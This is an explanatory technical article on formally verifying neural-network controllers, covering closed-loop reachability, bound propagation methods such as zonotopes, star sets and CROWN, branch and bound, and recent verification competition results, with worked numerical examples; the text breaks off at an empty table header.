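# Formal verification of learned controllers: how safety proofs are made, when they claim too much, and how they are checked against behaviour

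## What a safety proof for a learned controller says

A learned controller is a neural network that controls a physical system. It takes in measurements, such as speed and distance, and outputs commands, such as an acceleration or a steering angle. Engineers train it rather than write its rules, often by rewarding good outcomes in simulation (reinforcement learning) or by having it imitate an existing controller. The trained controller can work well in ordinary use yet respond very differently to two nearly identical inputs. Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that such a controller keeps its system safe in every situation of a stated kind. A program that searches for such proofs is called a verifier.

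*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) sets out twelve problems on which research groups compare their verifiers each year. One is an adaptive cruise control, in which a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons chooses a car's acceleration from the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. The car ahead suddenly brakes, and the verifier must determine whether the following car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. All four verifiers in the 2026 round proved that it does, though one did so for a slightly altered version of the system. How far these proofs apply to a car on a real road depends on exactly what they prove.

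### The closed loop and the safety claim

The physical system, or the set of equations that stands for it, is the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers that changes over time; for the cruise control these are the position, speed and acceleration of both cars. Three relations tie the plant to the network:

x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

y(t) = h(x(t))

u(t) = N(y(kδ)) for kδ ≤ t < (k+1)δ

The function f gives the state's rate of change, which depends on the state itself, the command u and a disturbance w. The disturbance represents uncontrolled influences such as wind and slope. The function h turns the state into the measurement y that the network N receives. The plant and controller, each acting on the other over time, form the closed loop. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) defines the same system without the disturbance.

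The last of the three relations describes sample-and-hold. The controller reads the measurement once every δ seconds and holds its command constant in between, while the plant keeps changing. In the cruise control δ is 0.1 s, so the network acts fifty times in five seconds. Whether the controller acts at intervals or continuously can change whether a property holds. Three of the four verifiers proved a property of a pendulum controller under sample-and-hold. The fourth, immrax, models the network as acting continuously, and Sasaki and colleagues report a simulated run of that version of the loop that violates the same property.

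A safety claim needs three more ingredients: a set X₀ of allowed starting states, a set W of allowed disturbances, and a set B of unsafe states. It then reads:

for every start in X₀, every disturbance with values in W and every time t from 0 to T, the state x(t) lies outside B.

In the cruise control example, taking lengths in metres, the lead car starts 79 to 100 m ahead at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the following car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s. A state is unsafe when the distance between the cars is less than 10 m plus the distance the following car would travel in 1.4 s at its current speed, which is about 52 m at the start. The horizon T is 5 s. The benchmark fixes the lead car's braking command at −2 m/s², so W adds no uncertainty here.

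Testing cannot establish a claim that holds "for every" start and disturbance, because each test records what happens for only one of each. The cruise control has four uncertain starting quantities, so trying ten values of each would take 10,000 runs and still would not establish what happens from the starts in between. Falsification steers tests towards trouble, searching for one concrete run that breaks the property, but a search that finds no such run guarantees nothing (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). Testing does have one advantage, which is that a tester can run the actual code in the actual car, whereas a proof is always about equations.

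### Why verifiers compute sets that are too large

A verifier works with sets of states so that it can cover infinitely many runs at once. The reachable set R(t) contains every state the closed loop can be in at time t, from any start in X₀ and under any disturbance in W. The safety claim is that R(t) and B have no state in common at any time t up to T.

R(t) usually cannot be computed. If the horizon is unlimited, no algorithm can decide in general whether a closed loop ever enters a given set. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows this using a two-counter machine, a primitive computer with a list of instructions and two counters that it can raise, lower or compare with zero. No program can tell for every such machine whether it will halt. Schilling and Zimmermann build a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden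 layers that computes one step of the machine, taking in the current line number and the two counters and returning their next values. Their plant only passes the network's output back as the next state. The closed loop therefore runs the machine step by step, and it reaches the target set exactly when the machine halts. The difficulty comes from the feedback alone, since the plant is trivial and there is only one starting state.

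A fixed horizon removes this obstacle for some systems. One example is a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, controlling a plant that moves in discrete steps by linear rules. If the starting set has flat faces, the reachable set after any number of steps is a finite collection of flat-faced pieces, which a program can in principle list. But the number of pieces may be enormous, and even for a single pass through the network the question is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Plants that move continuously are harder still. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) states that exact computation succeeds only in rare special cases, even for linear plants with no network. One reason, given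 in *Approximate Computation of Reach Sets in Hybrid Systems*, is that a starting set with flat faces can flow into a shape that no finite list of linear or polynomial inequalities describes.

Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set R̂(t) that contains R(t) and possibly other states. If R̂(t) has no state in common with B, then neither does R(t), so the verifier can prove the claim without computing R(t) exactly. If R̂(t) does overlap B, the check is inconclusive, because the model may never reach the states in the overlap.

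An under-approximation contains only states that the closed loop can reach, though perhaps not all of them. If it overlaps B, the property is false. *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems (2021)* notes that the gap between an under- and an over-approximation also shows how good the over-approximation is, which a user cannot tell from the over-approximation alone. For linear systems, Wetzlinger and colleagues compute both and refine them until the over-approximation proves the property or the under-approximation disproves it.

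### Verified, falsified, unknown

A verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means the over-approximation did not overlap the unsafe set. "Falsified" means the verifier found a concrete violation. "Unknown" means neither happened.

A simulated violation also needs to be confirmed, because numerical error could carry an ordinary simulation into the unsafe set. The verifier CORA first simulates random runs, and if one breaks the property, it computes a reachable set around that single run to confirm the violation.

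A result of "unknown" does not show whether the controller is safe. In the 2026 competition, JuliaReach returned "unknown" for a quadrotor that has to climb to a given height and stay there. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the same property for the same network, CROWN-Reach after splitting the starting set into 1,024 pieces. Splitting is the standard response to an inconclusive result. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the verifier bounds the function over a region and, if the bound is inconclusive, divides the region and bounds each part again, because the bounds tighten as the regions shrink.

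A verifier is sound if it never returns "safe" for an unsafe system, and complete if it proves every true property, given enough time. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless, so a verifier also needs a reasonable rate of success. Over an unlimited horizon, no sound verifier can be complete for all closed loops, so designers who must give up one of the two properties give up completeness. The construction of Schilling and Zimmermann shows why. It has one starting state and whole-number weights, so a program can run it exactly and will detect that the target is reached if it ever is. A sound and complete verifier running alongside would eventually prove all the other cases safe. Together the two programs would decide which machines halt, which is impossible.

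### Four conditions for the real system

A safety certificate is the answer "safe" together with the assumptions under which the verifier gave it. Soundness protects the step from the equations to the answer, which is only one of the steps between a certificate and a car. Four conditions have to hold:

- implementation: the code that runs in the vehicle computes the same commands as the network in the analysis;
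- model: the equations, the starting set and the disturbance bounds include everything the real system can do;
- computation: the computed sets contain every behaviour of the model;
- property: a system that stays out of B is in fact safe.

The first three ensure that the model's behaviour includes all real behaviour, and that the computed sets include all of the model's behaviour. The last links the unsafe set to actual harm. If any of them fails, the certificate can be optimistic, meaning that the system is certified safe although the real system can be unsafe.

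If the programmers who install the network compute the relative speed with the wrong sign, a shrinking gap enters the network as a growing one, and the car may accelerate towards the braking car ahead, even though every weight is correct. The proof is still valid, but it covers the controller with the correct sign, not the one installed in the car. Small steps outside the network are easy to miss. In another of the competition's problems, a cart with a rotating weight, the user must subtract 10 from the network's raw output to get the right command.

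The model condition fails if the road is icy, because the simulated brakes always deliver the commanded deceleration. In the benchmark's equations, the car's acceleration follows the command with a lag of about half a second and has no upper limit. The condition also fails if the driver ahead brakes harder than 2 m/s², as in any emergency stop, or if a third car cuts in at 20 m, which is far closer than any allowed starting distance.

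The computation condition would fail if, for example, the verifier divided the starting distances into pieces and a bug dropped the piece with the shortest ones. The program would print "verified", which would be true for the remaining pieces, but the collision happens from a starting distance in the piece it never checked.

The property condition is the only one that better verifiers cannot repair. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *Software Testing and Analysis*, define correctness as consistency with a specification, which leaves open whether the specification is the right one. The cruise control's specification covers only the first five seconds. By the benchmark's own equations, the lead car slows from 32 to about 23 m/s in that time and takes roughly sixteen seconds in all to stop. A controller that kept the required distance for five seconds and hit the lead car in the ninth second would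 still satisfy the property.

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the model condition with real hardware. The researchers trained twelve networks to steer a small racing car round hallway corners using 21 distance readings from a LiDAR, a laser range finder. For seven of the networks, their verifier proved that the car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds from any start within a strip 20 cm wide. They then ran each network ten times in a real hallway of the same dimensions. With most reflective surfaces covered, each verified network avoided the walls in eight to ten runs. In the unmodified hallway, five of the seven still avoided them in nine runs each, but the other two dropped from nine successful runs each to none and two.

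No one has found a mistake in the proofs. They assumed that every laser ray returns the distance to the wall it hits, but a ray that strikes a shiny surface can bounce away, so the car registers open space where there is a wall. A broken assumption removes the reason for believing the certificate, but it does not by itself make a system unsafe, and five of the networks did not crash. The two that crashed were the only ones for which the verifier had needed to divide the starting strip more finely. Ivanov and colleagues take that need as a sign that a network is sensitive to its inputs. This is a useful hint, though it is based on only ten runs per network.

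Evidence of this kind is scarce. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a review of 46 studies, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) list limited real-world validation among the persistent gaps. Manganaris and colleagues observe that methods which propagate sets through the plant and the network depend on highly accurate models and have succeeded mostly on small simulated robots.

Conservatism is the opposite of optimism, but the two are easy to confuse because both come from a set of the wrong size. A conservative analysis uses sets larger than necessary. It may fail to prove a safe controller safe, which wastes time and may lead engineers to reject a good controller, but it never produces a false "safe". Reducing optimism can increase conservatism. For example, if an engineer widens W to let the lead car brake at up to 8 m/s², the certificate covers more of what happens on roads,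 but the computed sets also grow. The verifier may then return "unknown", or find a violation that depends on a combination of events no real traffic produces.

In the racing car experiment, a conservative verifier failed to prove safety for a network that drove well. For this network, one of twelve, the verifier found no proof within the ten hours allowed for the finest division of the starting strip. Yet the network drove safely in all ten runs with the reflective surfaces covered and in eight of ten with them uncovered, far better than the two verified networks that kept hitting the wall.

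## Bounding the output of a neural network

Part of the conservatism in a closed-loop proof arises inside the controller, because the verifier has to enclose every command the network could give over a range of possible measurements. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, states the task as minimising some function c of the network's output over a given set of inputs. If c is the command itself, the minimum is the lowest command the controller can give. If c is a safety margin that must stay positive, a minimum above zero proves the property. A sound verifier needs only a number that is guaranteed to be at or below the true minimum.

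A loop small enough to work out by hand shows how much the methods differ in precision. The plant moves in steps, x⁺ = x + u, where x⁺ is the next state, and the controller is a network with two ReLU units:

u = −0.5·relu(x) + 0.5·relu(−x)

The starting states are all x in [−1, 1]. For positive x the first unit passes x on and the second outputs zero, so u = −0.5x. For negative x the second unit outputs −x, and u is again −0.5x. The next state is therefore always 0.5x, and the true next set is [−0.5, 0.5]. In a network with thousands of units no such shortcut is available, so a verifier works through the operations one at a time:

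z₁ = x, z₂ = −x

a₁ = relu(z₁), a₂ = relu(z₂)

u = −0.5a₁ + 0.5a₂

x⁺ = x + u

### Intervals

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper bound for each quantity from the bounds on the quantities before it. Here z₁ and z₂ both lie in [−1, 1], so a₁ and a₂ lie in [0, 1]. The command u is lowest when a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, and highest when a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1, so u lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding x, which lies in [−1, 1], gives x⁺ in [−1.5, 1.5], three times as wide as the true set.

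The interval [−0.5, 0.5] is exactly the range of commands the controller gives, so all of the error comes from the addition. A next state of 1.5 would require x = 1 and u = 0.5 together, but the controller gives that command only at x = −1. The interval for u does not record which command goes with which state, so the calculation loses the controller's corrective effect, and a loop that halves its state appears to enlarge it. Everett notes that some closed-loop methods have this limitation and assume that the controller could output its extreme values at every state.

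Computing interval bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but the bounds get looser with depth, even in a network that only adds and subtracts. Suppose each layer turns two numbers p and q into p + q and p − q. Two such layers return 2p and 2q, so inputs from [−1, 1] give outputs in [−2, 2]. The intervals, however, double in width at each layer, which gives [−4, 4]. After ten layers they are 32 times too wide.

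### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope preserves the relationships between quantities by expressing them all in terms of shared symbols, each ranging from −1 to 1. In the example, x = ε₁, so z₁ = ε₁ and z₂ = −ε₁. Adding these expressions or multiplying them by constants is exact, which removes the error in the ten-layer network.

The ReLU is not linear, so the method encloses it in a band between two parallel lines and adds a new symbol for the position within the band. For a unit whose input runs from −1 to 1, the band lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5:

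a₁ = 0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂

a₂ = −0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₃

Substituting these into u and then into x⁺ gives

x⁺ = 0.5ε₁ − 0.125ε₂ + 0.125ε₃

which ranges over [−0.75, 0.75]. The first term is the correct answer. The excess of 0.25 on each side comes from ε₂ and ε₃, which vary freely even though x in fact determines both. Every unit that needs a band adds another symbol, so the description grows as it passes through the network.

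A star set also uses shared symbols, but with linear inequalities between them. It bounds each ReLU with a triangle instead of a band, defined by a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ 0.5z + 0.5. Finding the highest next state is then a linear program, which means maximising a linear expression under linear constraints. For a given x, the expression x − 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₂ is largest when a₁ is as small as allowed, namely relu(x), and a₂ is as large as allowed, namely 0.5 − 0.5x. That leaves 0.75x + 0.25 − 0.5·relu(x), which has its maximum of 0.5 at x = 1. The lower end follows by symmetry, so the star set yields the exact range [−0.5, 0.5]. It still overestimates the next states reachable from individual values of x. At x = 0, for example, it allows any x⁺ between −0.25 and 0.25, when only 0 is possible.

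Solving a linear program for each bound takes much longer than adding up coefficients. Star sets can also be exact throughout if the verifier splits a set in two at each unit that could be either on or off, but the number of sets can then double each time.

Current verifiers use both kinds of set. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the tools in an annual contest for network verifiers. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, and nnenum and NNV use star sets. NNV starts with a coarse star approximation, uses a tighter one if that proves nothing, and runs the exact computation only if both fail.

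### Linear relaxation

The tools of the CROWN family enclose every nonlinear operation between two linear functions, which need not be parallel. What they need for a ReLU unit is the range [l, h] of its input z. If h ≤ 0, the unit is always off and outputs 0. If l ≥ 0, it is always on and outputs z. In both cases the unit is stable and the enclosure is exact. If l < 0 < h, the unit is unstable, and the two lines are

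αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the input range. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any value from 0 to 1, because every such line stays on or below the ReLU.

The calculation runs backwards from the quantity of interest. To bound x⁺ = x − 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₂ from above, the verifier replaces each term by something at least as large. Since a₂ has a positive coefficient, its upper line goes in, which is 0.5 − 0.5x for the range [−1, 1]. Since a₁ has a negative coefficient, its lower line goes in. With lower slope 0 this gives

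x⁺ ≤ x − 0 + 0.5(0.5 − 0.5x) = 0.75x + 0.25

which is at most 1, at x = 1. The bound from below uses the lines the other way round and gives x⁺ ≥ 0.75x − 0.25, which is at least −1. The result is [−1, 1].

With lower slope 1, the line below a₁ is x itself:

x⁺ ≤ x − 0.5x + 0.5(0.5 − 0.5x) = 0.25x + 0.25

This is at most 0.5. The lower bound on x⁺ is 0.25x − 0.25, which is at least −0.5. The earlier bound was twice as wide as the exact range, and changing one slope has made it exact.

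In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain in the formula. It can then find the extreme values directly, because a linear function over a box reaches its extremes at corners, and the signs of the coefficients determine which corners. The upper lines require a range [l, h] for every unit, which Li and colleagues compute by running the same procedure on that unit as if it were the output. A single pass takes about as much computation as the gradient calculation used in training. The number of passes grows with the number of hidden units, but a graphics processor (GPU) can run many at once.

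The same scheme works for functions other than ReLU. For a sine, the two lines are tangents or chords, depending on how the curve bends over the range. For a product xy with x ≥ l₁ and y ≥ l₂, one valid lower bound is l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂, from multiplying out (x − l₁)(y − l₂) ≥ 0. A verifier can therefore put the plant's equations and the network into one calculation. The result in the worked example depended on this, because the bounds on u were formulas in x and part of x cancelled in the sum x + u. A numerical range for u, however tight, could not have bounded the sum more tightly than [−1.5, 1.5].

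### Choosing the slopes

With the slope α left open, the calculation above gives

−(1 − α/2) ≤ x⁺ ≤ 1 − α/2

Every α from 0 to 1 yields a valid bound, and α = 0.5 reproduces the zonotope's [−0.75, 0.75]. A poor choice of slope can only loosen the bound, so a program can search for a good one without losing soundness. α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, adjusting the slopes step by step to tighten the bound. In the example, the upper bound falls by half of any increase in α, so the search ends at α = 1.

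A slope of 1 is not always best for the lower line. Over the same range [−1, 1], the lowest output of a single ReLU is 0. A lower line of slope 0 gives that bound exactly, while one of slope 1 gives −1. The best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the unit's output, and it can differ between the upper and lower bounds. α-CROWN therefore gives each unstable unit a separate slope for each bound, and optimises the ranges of the hidden units together with the final result. Each step of this optimisation requires another pass through the network.

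### Where the excess comes from

At z = 0 the ReLU outputs 0, while its upper line is at −lh/(h − l). The gap between them is 0.5 for the range [−1, 1] and about 0.09 for [−0.1, 1], where the unit is nearly always on. Halving both ends of a range halves the gap. Narrow input sets therefore have tight bounds, because each unstable unit contributes less error and also because fewer units are unstable. If no units are unstable, the network is linear over the whole input set and linear relaxation is exact.

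The error compounds with depth because excess width in one layer's bounds widens the input ranges of the next layer, which enlarges the gaps there and makes the input ranges of more units span zero. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to bound. Kaulen and colleagues describe a program, ReLUSplitter, that rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but formerly stable units become unstable, which makes a solved test problem hard again.

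Engineers can also train a network so that its bounds stay tight. One of the contest's benchmarks contains networks that its proposers trained with interval bounds or with sets of inputs to make them easier to verify. Once a network is trained, the remaining option is to make the ranges smaller.

### Splitting

Splitting the starting set at x = 0 makes both units of the example stable on each half. On [0, 1] the first unit is on and the second is off, so a₁ = x, a₂ = 0 and x⁺ = 0.5x, which covers [0, 0.5]. On [−1, 0] the first unit is off and the second is on, so a₁ = 0, a₂ = −x and x⁺ = 0.5x, which covers [−0.5, 0]. Together the halves give the exact set, [−0.5, 0.5], regardless of the verifier's choice of slope.

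Splitting also tightens interval bounds, but more slowly. The same cut gives [−0.5, 1] for the right half and [−1, 0.5] for the left, because the method still ignores the connection between x and u within each half. A uniform grid of 128 pieces brings the result down to about [−0.508, 0.508]. Everett describes simulation-guided splitting, which avoids most of that work. The program first runs sample inputs through the network and records the range of their outputs. It then stops dividing any piece whose bound already lies inside that range, since a tighter bound there could not shrink the overall result. If the samples here include x = −1 and x = 1, their outputs cover [−0.5, 0.5]. Only the pieces at the two outer ends then need further halving, and 14 pieces give the same bound as the uniform grid of 128.

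When there are several inputs, the verifier must also choose which one to cut. α,β-CROWN, the tool that Li and colleagues present, already has a linear lower bound for the piece, so it can multiply the size of each input's coefficient by the width of that input's range and cut the input with the largest product, which contributes most to the spread of the bound. Li and colleagues usually prefer this rule to cutting the widest input, though they warn that it does not always help. The tool can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a GPU. This cycle of bounding and cutting is usually called branch and bound.

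Input splitting suits controllers with few inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into eight parts produces 32,768 pieces, which is manageable. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each of them would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. For networks with this many inputs, verifiers split on neurons instead, choosing an unstable neuron and treating "on" and "off" as separate cases.

A neuron split adds a condition that a box of inputs cannot express in general, and plain bound propagation makes no use of it. Suppose the verifier switches off the first unit of the example, which means x ≤ 0, but keeps calculating over the whole range [−1, 1]. Then a₁ = 0, and the upper bound is 0.75x + 0.25. Its maximum is 1, at x = 1, which is a state where the first unit is on. β-CROWN brings the condition back as an extra term. Since −x is never negative in this case, adding β·(−x) with β ≥ 0 keeps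 the upper bound valid:

x⁺ ≤ (0.75 − β)x + 0.25

At β = 0.75 the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.25. In the other case the first unit is on, so a₁ = x and x⁺ ≤ 0.25x + 0.25, which is at most 0.5. The exact upper end is the larger of the two bounds, 0.5. The verifier tunes both β and the slopes by gradient steps, so it can handle neuron splits without solving a linear program for every case.

Splitting on neurons always ends, because once the verifier has fixed every unstable unit as active or inactive, the network is linear in each case, leaving only a linear program to solve. Input splitting may never end if the property holds without any margin. With intervals, no finite number of cuts proves that x⁺ ≤ 0.5 in the example, because the bound on the outermost piece always slightly exceeds 0.5.

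### Exact encodings and the limits of speed

A verifier can also hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. In mixed-integer programming some variables may take only whole values, and one such variable δ per unstable unit is enough to describe the ReLU exactly:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ hδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ), with δ either 0 or 1.

The conditions force a = z when δ = 1 and a = 0 when δ = 0. For the worked example, the solver finds the maximum 0.5 at x = 1, with the first unit on and the second off. If δ may also take values between 0 and 1, the four inequalities describe exactly the triangle of the star sets. Solvers start from this easier problem and then branch on the δ's. An exact solver therefore goes through much the same cycle as branch and bound, but with more computation in each case. Tight values of l and h shrink the triangle and reduce branching, so for smaller networks α,β-CROWN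 first computes the ranges with α-CROWN and then passes them to a mixed-integer solver.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines a search over true-or-false choices with a solver for arithmetic. The verifier assumes that the property fails and looks for a contradiction. To prove x⁺ ≤ 0.6 in the example, it assumes x⁺ > 0.6 and tries switching the second unit on. Then a₂ = −x with x ≤ 0, so x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.5a₁, which cannot be positive whether the first unit is on or off. The solver records that the second unit must be off and never revisits the two combinations in which it is on. With that unit off, x⁺ = x − 0.5a₁. Since a₁ is at least x, x⁺ is at most 0.5x, which is at most 0.5. This also contradicts the assumption, so the property holds. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, learns from conflicts in this way and checks each partial choice with bounds rather than exact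 arithmetic.

Such shortcuts matter because k unstable units allow up to 2ᵏ combinations of on and off. The exact problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a violation is easy to confirm once found, since knowing whether each unit is on or off leaves only a linear program to solve. It is NP-hard because 3-SAT, a known hard problem, can be turned into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them.

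The translation can use one input per variable, ranging from 0 for false to 1 for true. For the clause above, the unit relu(1 − A − (1 − B) − C) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these units over all clauses, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. This works only for inputs that are exactly 0 or 1, so the network needs a second output to check for that. Two more units per variable compute relu(A) − relu(2A − 1), which is zero at A = 0 and A = 1 and positive in between, and the second output is the sum of these values. The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0. An algorithm that answered such questions quickly for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known algorithm does.

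NP-completeness concerns the worst case as problems grow, so moderate instances may still be easy. A VNN-COMP benchmark tests such instances by turning 100 formulas, each with 2 to 100 variables, into networks with a single hidden layer. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100, while PyRAT solved 59 and nnenum solved 44.

### What current tools can handle

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025, and seven tools remained after one team withdrew. The organisers ran them on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the participants vote for it. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often between 20 seconds and two minutes. A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

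α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 of 1,600 possible points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. On the regular track it solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95%, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. A single benchmark of small sentence classifiers supplies 1,080 of those instances, and without it the share is 92%. All 124 failures occurred on four image-recognition benchmarks, 71 of them on one called CIFAR-100. The table shows how its success varied over both tracks.

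| Benchmark (2025) | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU, stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| ViT, small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
| ReLUSplitter, networks with added unstable units | 13,000–625,000 | 5–3,000 | 220 | 77.7% |
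| CIFAR-100, image recognition | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet, image recognition | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| VGGNet16, image recognition | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool had no trouble with the largest network in the table, but it failed more than a third of the time on transformers with about one two-thousandth as many parameters. Transformers are harder partly because they multiply and normalise quantities that all depend on the input. The difficulty also depends on the properties being checked. Some of the VGGNet16 properties let only a single pixel vary, which leaves most units stable. For CIFAR-100 and the transformers, the proposers removed the images on which basic bound propagation already succeeds, so those shares cover only the harder cases.

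The tools' results differed most on the networks rewritten by ReLUSplitter, where second-placed PyRAT solved 35% of the instances, less than half of the leader's share. NNV answered "verified" for 95% of the CIFAR-100 instances, which seems to contradict the ranking. But 19 of those 190 answers counted as wrong once the organisers allowed for rounding in the counterexamples, and NNV can also use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

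The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks, including CIFAR-100 and the transformers, so the choice of problems may somewhat favour its methods. But the tool's lead does not depend on this, because it came first or shared first place on 14 of the 16 regular benchmarks, most of which came from other groups. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on one design, linear bound propagation on GPUs within branch and bound. Tools have also become much faster on small networks. When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu problems, solving one took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

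The July 2026 edition was larger, with eleven teams entering thirteen tools and 30 benchmarks containing 3,618 instances on 553 networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN won again, followed by a newcomer, Vibecheck, and then PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Seven of the nine benchmarks from the previous year's extended track, including VGGNet16 and the transformers, received enough votes for the regular track, which suggests that more tools can now attempt such networks.

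Vibecheck combines most of the methods above, from zonotopes and star sets to optimised slopes and mixed-integer programming, with branch and bound on a GPU. Two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. By contrast, SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It still finished ninth, ahead of nnenum, but the ranking partly reflects how many benchmarks a tool attempted, and SuperSimple attempted all of them while nnenum attempted only twelve.

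Controllers are small by these standards. The cruise control network from the closed-loop competition has about 1,800 parameters and five inputs, and current tools can easily bound a single pass through it. VNN-COMP tests only single passes, and Sasaki and colleagues describe their competition as its complement for closed loops. To cover five seconds of driving, a verifier has to bound the network fifty times in succession, and the input ranges at each step include any overestimation from earlier steps.

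## Computing the states a controlled system can reach

A verifier works through a closed loop one control period at a time. At the start of a period it has a set R̂ that contains every state the system can be in when the controller reads its sensors. It then takes four steps:

1. It works out which measurements the states in R̂ can produce and bounds the network's output over them, which gives a set U of possible commands.
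2. It encloses every motion the plant can make during the next δ seconds, starting anywhere in R̂, with any constant command from U and any disturbance from W.
3. It checks that this enclosure has no state in common with the unsafe set B.
4. It takes the part of the enclosure that belongs to the end of the period as the new R̂.

The cruise control problem needs fifty rounds of this. No step leaves out a state the system can reach, so if all fifty enclosures avoid B, the property holds.

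The enclosures from step 2 join end to end to form a flowpipe, a tube through the state space that contains the system at every moment of the run, including the moments between readings. A car at 30 m/s travels 3 m between readings taken 0.1 s apart, so it could pass through a thin unsafe region without being in it at any reading.

When a property requires the system to reach a goal, the verifier must show that a set from the flowpipe lies entirely inside the goal, so overestimating the set in any direction can make the proof fail. In the competition's unicycle problem, a simple model of a car has to reach a small target region within ten seconds, and in simulations it arrives only at the last moment. An enclosure of the final time interval would include states from just before the arrival, so JuliaReach evaluates its formula at exactly t = 10.

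### Enclosing the motion between readings

Ordinary simulation advances the plant in small time steps and accepts a small error in each. A verifier has to bound that error for all starting states at once. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach do this with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial in time and the starting state, plus an interval, called the remainder, that contains the polynomial's error.

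Take the plant x′ = −x, with starts x₀ in [−1, 1] and a period of 0.1 s. A simple first polynomial is x₀ − x₀t, a straight line with the right initial slope. The verifier guesses a remainder, say [−0.006, 0.006], and tests the guess by inserting the polynomial plus the remainder into the right-hand side of the equation and integrating. The result is

x₀ − x₀t + x₀t²/2, with an error of at most 0.1 × 0.006 = 0.0006.

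The new term x₀t²/2 is at most 0.005 in size, so the result differs from the original line by at most 0.0056, which is less than the guessed 0.006. Integration therefore maps the tube around the line into itself, and by a fixed-point theorem the true solution stays inside the tube throughout the period. That solution is x₀e⁻ᵗ, which differs from the line by at most 0.0048. If the result does not fit inside the tube, the verifier tries a wider remainder or a shorter time step.

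For a nonlinear plant, the verifier has to multiply polynomials, and each multiplication raises their order. It drops the terms above an order that the user sets by hand and adds their range to the remainder. For the cruise control, JuliaReach keeps terms up to fifth order in time but only first order in the starting state.

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. Like ordinary zonotopes, they describe a set with shared symbols that range from −1 to 1, but they also allow powers and products of the symbols, so the sets can be curved. The pair (ε, ε²) describes an arc of a parabola. An ordinary zonotope can only enclose this arc in a larger set, such as the rectangle (ε₁, 0.5 + 0.5ε₂). Curved sets arise with vehicles. For example, a car that drives a fixed distance in an uncertain direction ends up somewhere on an arc.

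The verifier also has to connect the plant's enclosure to the bounds on the network. CORA passes the same polynomial zonotopes through both the plant and the network. CROWN-Reach computes linear bounds on the command as a function of the state and inserts them into the Taylor models, which preserves the link between state and command. JuliaReach switches between Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. The fourth tool in the 2026 competition, immrax, builds a larger system whose state consists of bounds on the original system's state, and a single trajectory of the larger system gives the reachable sets. This is very fast, taking 0.12 s for the cruise control.

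In the unicycle problem, a small bounded disturbance affects the car's acceleration. JuliaReach models it as a constant of unknown size, so its proof does not cover disturbances that change during the run.

### How boxes make the error grow

Small errors in one period become large ones after many. The loop x⁺ = x + u, in which the network always commands u = −0.5x, halves its state at every step, so from starts in [−1, 1] the true set has radius 0.125 after three steps. The computed radius depends on how the verifier bounds the network, even if it stores the result as a plain interval after each step in every case:

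| Method of bounding each step | Radius after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
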